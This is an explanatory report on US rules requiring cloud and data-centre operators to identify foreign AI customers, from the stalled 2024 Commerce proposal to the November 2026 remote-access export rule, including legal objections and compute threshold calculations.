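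Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, argued that the proposal would violate that Act. Richard Salgado had run law enforcement matters at Google, and Robert Litt had been the top lawyer for the US intelligence agencies. The Department relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, but courts generally prefer a later, more specific statute like the Stored Communications Act, and an executive order cannot override either. Salgado and Litt acknowledged that the Department might have an explanation, but it had not given one in the proposal.

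The Center for Democracy & Technology also argued that the government could not require routine disclosure of customer records under the Act. But it said providers could lawfully collect and keep identity records, because the Act restricts only disclosure. The government could also still get a particular customer's records with a subpoena, although it might need a court order for the log of internet addresses.

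The Department might have avoided this by telling providers to obtain each customer's consent in the contract, although a court might doubt consent that the government had made a condition of service. It could also have required customers to report their own training runs, since the Act restricts only the provider, but that would be difficult to enforce against a company in Singapore.

The coalition raised two objections to the use of IEEPA. The law covers transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, yet providers would have to question American customers to find the foreign ones. It also bars the president from regulating the flow of information across borders, even indirectly, and the coalition argued that proxy and domain resolution services do little except move information. The second objection is strong for those services but much weaker for a rented cluster of AI chips. The Department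 could have removed most of the problem, and lost little, by excluding the three disputed kinds of service from the rule.

The coalition also objected to the plan to define reportable models later, in interpretive rules issued without public comment. It argued that such a rule can only explain what a regulation already means, citing *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996). In that case, the department had interpreted a regulation requiring enclosures strong enough for the animals inside to mean that dangerous animals needed an eight-foot fence. A federal appeals court held that the department could not derive that number by interpretation and had to take comments first.

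A threshold of 10^26 operations has the same problem, because nobody could derive it from the phrase "could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". The Bureau weakened its case by describing its future determinations as binding. It could have proposed an initial number for comment with the rest of the rule, even if it wanted to make later changes quickly.

### Can providers see what their customers train?

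The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said that providers cannot monitor what customers run, so they cannot know when a customer is training an AI model. Even with access, it said, most would lack the staff to judge whether a model met the Department's conditions. It asked that providers be allowed to rely on a customer's own statement.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim described what cloud providers can learn about a customer's computing use without looking at any code or data. Egan was at the Harvard Kennedy School and Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they know which chips a customer used and for how long. Customers placing large orders also have to negotiate in advance and specify how the chips should be connected.

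A customer would need about 28 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 operations, even if its H100 chips always ran at peak speed. Nearly all customers use less than that, so a provider could ignore them and question only the few who use more.

Egan and Heim accepted that providers often cannot tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one for millions of users, since both take a great many chips. Developers also use computing power on trial runs and revisions, so a project's total may be two to four times what the training itself needed. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. So the coalition was right that providers cannot see the model, but they can see its size, which was the only technical condition the Department had suggested.

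Capability is a much worse test for deciding which models to cover. The Center for Democracy & Technology noted that existing models already help people write code and find flaws in software, and that almost any model that generates text could produce disinformation. It could not see which large models the definition would exclude. In practice, the numerical threshold alone would have determined which models were covered.

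Egan and Heim made the best case for customer checks, and their scheme was narrower than the Department's. They would have applied thorough checks only to customers near or above a threshold of roughly the computing power used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They cited an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $50 million, so only a handful of customers would have faced these checks, and all could have afforded the paperwork. Providers would have tracked each customer's total computing use, issued warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cut off anyone who crossed it without completing the checks.

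They wanted this because they saw rented computing as easier to control than exported hardware. Once a chip is exported, the United States cannot take it back or see what its owner does with it, whereas a provider can switch off a rented chip at any moment. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because they thought it would push those customers toward Chinese suppliers. They wanted the government to find out who was using large amounts of computing power before deciding whom to restrict.

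The Department wanted providers to report every foreign training run above the threshold. Egan and Heim suggested that providers check all customers of that size but report only those that fit a high-risk profile, for instance because of strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for far more computing power than leading models need. Kelip, the hypothetical Singapore company with a model for translating contracts, would have had to identify its owners and state its purpose, but its provider might have had nothing to report. This approach would have spared many ordinary companies from being reported, but it would have required providers to make judgments that the Department's simpler rule did not.

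Egan and Heim acknowledged that bank rules had not worked smoothly. American regulators barely enforced the cash-reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a surge of reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Egan and Heim expected AI developers to try to evade cloud rules too, by splitting a large project among several providers. To detect this, providers would have to compare customer records with their competitors, which the researchers warned antitrust law might prevent unless the government issued guidance or Congress protected the exchange.

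## What happened after the AI order was rescinded in January 2025

The Commerce Department still had no final rule when Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, almost nine months after the comment period closed. That day he signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked Biden's 2023 order, one of the proposed rule's two legal bases. The other, Trump's own 2021 order, remained in effect.

### What lapsed and what survived

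A national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. When Trump renewed the cyber emergency in March 2025, the White House (2025) listed the 2021 order among the steps taken under it and marked the 2023 AI order as revoked. He renewed the emergency again on March 24, 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2026), and his message to Congress describes the two orders in the same way (congress.wiki, *Record*, 2026). So the 2021 order still stood in the spring of 2026, and the emergency behind it runs to April 1, 2027, unless Trump ends or renews it before then.

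The two orders supported different parts of the 2024 proposal:

| Part of the proposal | Order behind it | Position since January 20, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on foreign customers | 2021 | Mandate remains |
| Exemption for abuse deterrence programs | 2021 | Mandate remains |
| Special measures | 2021 | Power remains, but the Secretary cannot use it yet |
| Reports of large AI training runs | 2023 | Mandate gone |
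| Identity checks by foreign resellers | 2023 | Mandate gone |

Without the reseller checks, the 2021 order would still require an American provider to identify a Malaysian reseller, because the reseller is itself a foreign customer. But the reseller would have no clear duty to identify Kelip, the hypothetical Singapore company that rents from it, so investigators would again find only the reseller's name in the American provider's records.

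The revocation withdrew the Department's instructions but left the emergency-powers law behind them unchanged. A president could order training reports again under the same emergency, though the objection based on the Stored Communications Act would still apply.

The proposed rule seems to be dormant. There is no known final rule, withdrawal notice or current agenda entry under its regulatory number, 0694-AJ35. An agency can leave a proposal open for years without announcing anything, so it is impossible to tell whether the Department has abandoned this one or only paused it. Either way, the proposal is not binding. American cloud companies must obey sanctions and export law, which bar them from serving some customers, but they have no federal duty to run a customer identification program like a bank's. The delay has also prevented the Department from using special measures for almost six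 years, since those require final identity rules first.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the May 2025 guidance

A week before Biden left office, his administration had issued another rule that affected cloud companies, under export-control law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, revised the controls on advanced chips and added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Chip exports worldwide would have required licenses, on terms that varied by tier of country.

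The control on weights gave cloud providers a reason to question their customers. A foreign company might train a model on rented American machines and then send the weights to its home country, which could be an export that needed a license. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) warned that in some cases the provider would have aided and abetted a violation. It advised providers to ask whether the customer meant to export the model, and to apply for a license if so. This duty is much lighter than the one in the 2024 proposal, since a provider could meet it with one well-documented question.

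Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13 the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, as *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported. The formal rescission took another 18 months.

The Bureau also issued a policy statement that day on foreign cloud companies that train models for customers headquartered in China. In it, the Bureau warned chip suppliers that they may need a license if they know that a cloud company will use the chips for such training and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The statement applied existing controls and set no computing threshold. A supplier could rarely know how a cloud company's customer would use a model that had not yet been trained, so the warning probably affected only the most blatant cases.

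### Customer checks for chips sold to China

The term "Know Your Customer" returned in January 2026 in a rule that loosened export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers exports to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The Bureau previously presumed that it would deny licenses for these chips. It now reviews each application on its merits if the exporter certifies that it meets a list of conditions. Some of the conditions protect American buyers, such as the requirement that shipments of a chip to China and Macau not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.

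The buyer in China must also use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The application must describe those procedures and the buyer's physical security, and commit the receiving facility to limiting the cloud services it offers on the chips. The exporter must list the remote users located in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, along with any whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places.

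These checks have a narrower aim than those in the 2024 proposal. The buyer screens for parties that export law already prohibits, and the rule does not forbid it from serving ordinary Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected only about 100 more applications a year, so its officials could plausibly read each buyer's procedures. They could hardly have done that for every small reseller under the 2024 proposal.

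The weakness is that a Chinese data center would screen its own customers, in a country where American officials cannot easily carry out inspections. The Bureau plans to confirm exporters' certifications routinely, and it can refuse later licenses to a buyer it distrusts. But a cloud company's customers change constantly, so a list that was accurate on the day of the application would soon be out of date unless the buyer kept adding to it.

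### How the November 2026 rule reaches rented chips

Until late 2026, export law treated owning chips and renting them differently. Shipping advanced AI chips to a Chinese company's own data center in Malaysia required a license. In guidance of May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained that this requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule and still applied. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to the same Chinese company without a license. The Bureau had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

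The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, narrows that gap by regulating the chips. Under the new section, 15 CFR 744.24, a person needs a license to export advanced AI chips, reexport them between foreign countries or transfer them within one, on two conditions:

- the person knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power;
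- that power goes "to or for" a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

The Bureau will review applications case by case.

The requirement can also apply long after delivery. Suppose a Thai data center imports 2,000 chips to serve local banks, and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. The rule treats the new use as a transfer, so the operator needs a license before the Chinese company starts work. The operator needs one even if it bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers chips bought inside a foreign-made server, because it lacks the usual exemption from US export rules for foreign products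 with only a little American content.

The Bureau describes the control as applying to overseas data centers. Chips that stay in Virginia are never exported or transferred abroad, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent them without a license under this section. The 2024 proposal would have covered American providers but not their foreign subsidiaries, while the new rule covers data centers abroad, whoever owns them.

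A separate part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will divert them. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. Kelip's Malaysian supplier would therefore need a license for new chips even if it had no Chinese customers.

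### The threshold in chips

A "significant" volume means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). This unit multiplies a chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it is working on. Nvidia rates the main version of its H100 at about 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits:

- 989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP per chip
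- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

The chip runs about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but the numbers are half as long, so its TPP stays the same. Using TPP therefore avoids the 2023 order's ambiguity about precision. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so it takes roughly 330 of them to reach the threshold.

The new threshold is far lower than the 2023 order's threshold of about 100,000 H100s and 10^26 operations. At 40 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform that many operations. Renting those chips at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier costs about $1.1 million a month, which many companies could afford.

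The two tests also measure different things. TPP measures computing capacity, regardless of how long a customer uses the chips. A Chinese company exceeds the threshold by renting 800 H100s for a week but not by renting 700 for a year, even though the 700 could perform almost 9 × 10^24 operations, a little less than a tenth of the 2023 figure.

An operator must add up the capacity of "linked data centers", which are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. This prevents it from staying under the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings, which was possible under the 2023 test because that test covered only machines in a single datacenter. A customer might still rent 500 chips from each of two unrelated operators, and neither would have an obvious way to know about the other rental.

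It is less clear how to count several customers in one data center. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s there, each is far below the threshold, but together they exceed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power for "an entity", which suggests counting each company separately, while the law firm Morrison Foerster refers to the total supplied to "companies". The firm calls the aggregation method a key issue for public comments and suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

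### Who counts as a Chinese customer

Whether the rule applies depends on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. Kelip is headquartered in Singapore and has no parent company, so a data center could rent it any number of chips without triggering the remote-access control. If a company in Shenzhen bought Kelip outright, the same contract would need a license once it exceeded the threshold.

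Partial ownership is harder to assess. If the Shenzhen company bought Mei Tan's 30 percent stake instead, it would not normally become Kelip's parent, so the license requirement would probably not apply. But the Bureau expects data centers to look into "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed countries, which would include that stake. The operator would have to ask about the stake and decide whether it gave the Shenzhen company enough control to matter.

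The words "to or for" and "indirect" extend the operator's checks beyond the company named on the contract. Kelip could be training a model for a Chinese client or reselling its capacity to one. A data center that checked only Kelip's Singapore registration could miss that client. The revoked 2023 order had made foreign resellers responsible for part of this work, but the new rule leaves the operator to work out how to learn about customers it doesn't deal with directly.

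### Does the rule require identity checks?

The key term is "knowledge", which is as broad here as in the 2024 proposal and so includes deliberate ignorance. A chip exporter that ships 5,000 chips to a new data center with no announced customers can help protect itself by asking who will use them, but not by avoiding the question.

In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says that data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories "are required to perform robust due diligence on their customers". It describes these checks as part of complying with the license requirement. This seems to fall short of a KYC rule, because the summary does not specify which customer details to collect, when to verify them or which records to keep. The 2024 proposal would have specified all three. Operators probably have to apply the license requirement correctly but may choose how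 to do so. That makes an identity check prudent for small customers and close to unavoidable for a customer near the threshold.

One advantage of this approach is that the operator needs to question only customers that rent hundreds of chips, much as Egan and Heim had proposed. But it gives a careful operator no safe harbor. A bank that follows its identification program can show that it took the steps the rule lists, even if a customer deceives it, while a data center has to guess how much checking the Bureau will later consider robust.

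The task is harder because the license requirement exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social network. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent several thousand chips without a license to rank its products. The same chips can train a language model, so the operator would need to know how the retailer was using them. An operator can identify a large customer from billing records, but those records are poor evidence of what the customer is using the chips for.

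### Existing contracts and early reactions

Data centers that supplied a significant volume to Chinese companies before the rule came out have until February 17, 2027 (90 days from November 19, 2026), to obtain a license if they want to continue. Whether they meet that deadline depends as much on how quickly the Bureau reviews their applications as on when they apply. Those without a license "face future export restrictions", which threaten their supply of new chips. Losing that supply could cost a data center that plans to expand more than a fine would.

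The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the Bureau's claims about the legal status of such earlier arrangements "contestable". The doubt is understandable, because the Bureau's published position for 17 years was that renting out computing capacity was not an export. The firm also says parts of the rule surprised the industry and urges companies to consider raising their concerns before the comment period closes on January 19, 2027.

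By then the rule will have been in force for two months. Export-control law lets the Bureau skip the usual comment period before a rule takes effect, and the Bureau also did so for the January 2026 rule. The 2024 proposal went through the ordinary process and stalled.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Operators will be asking the Bureau to interpret thresholds and exemptions that other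 officials drafted.

The Remote Access Security Act would give the Bureau clearer authority over cloud rentals by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let it control a foreign person's use of a listed chip over a network. The Bureau could then require a license for a rental, including a rental of chips in Virginia, without first having to find an export or a transfer of hardware. The House of Representatives passed versions of the bill in September 2024 and January 2026, but the Senate would also have to pass it. Congress passed the 2018 act as part of an annual defense bill and could pass this one the same way.
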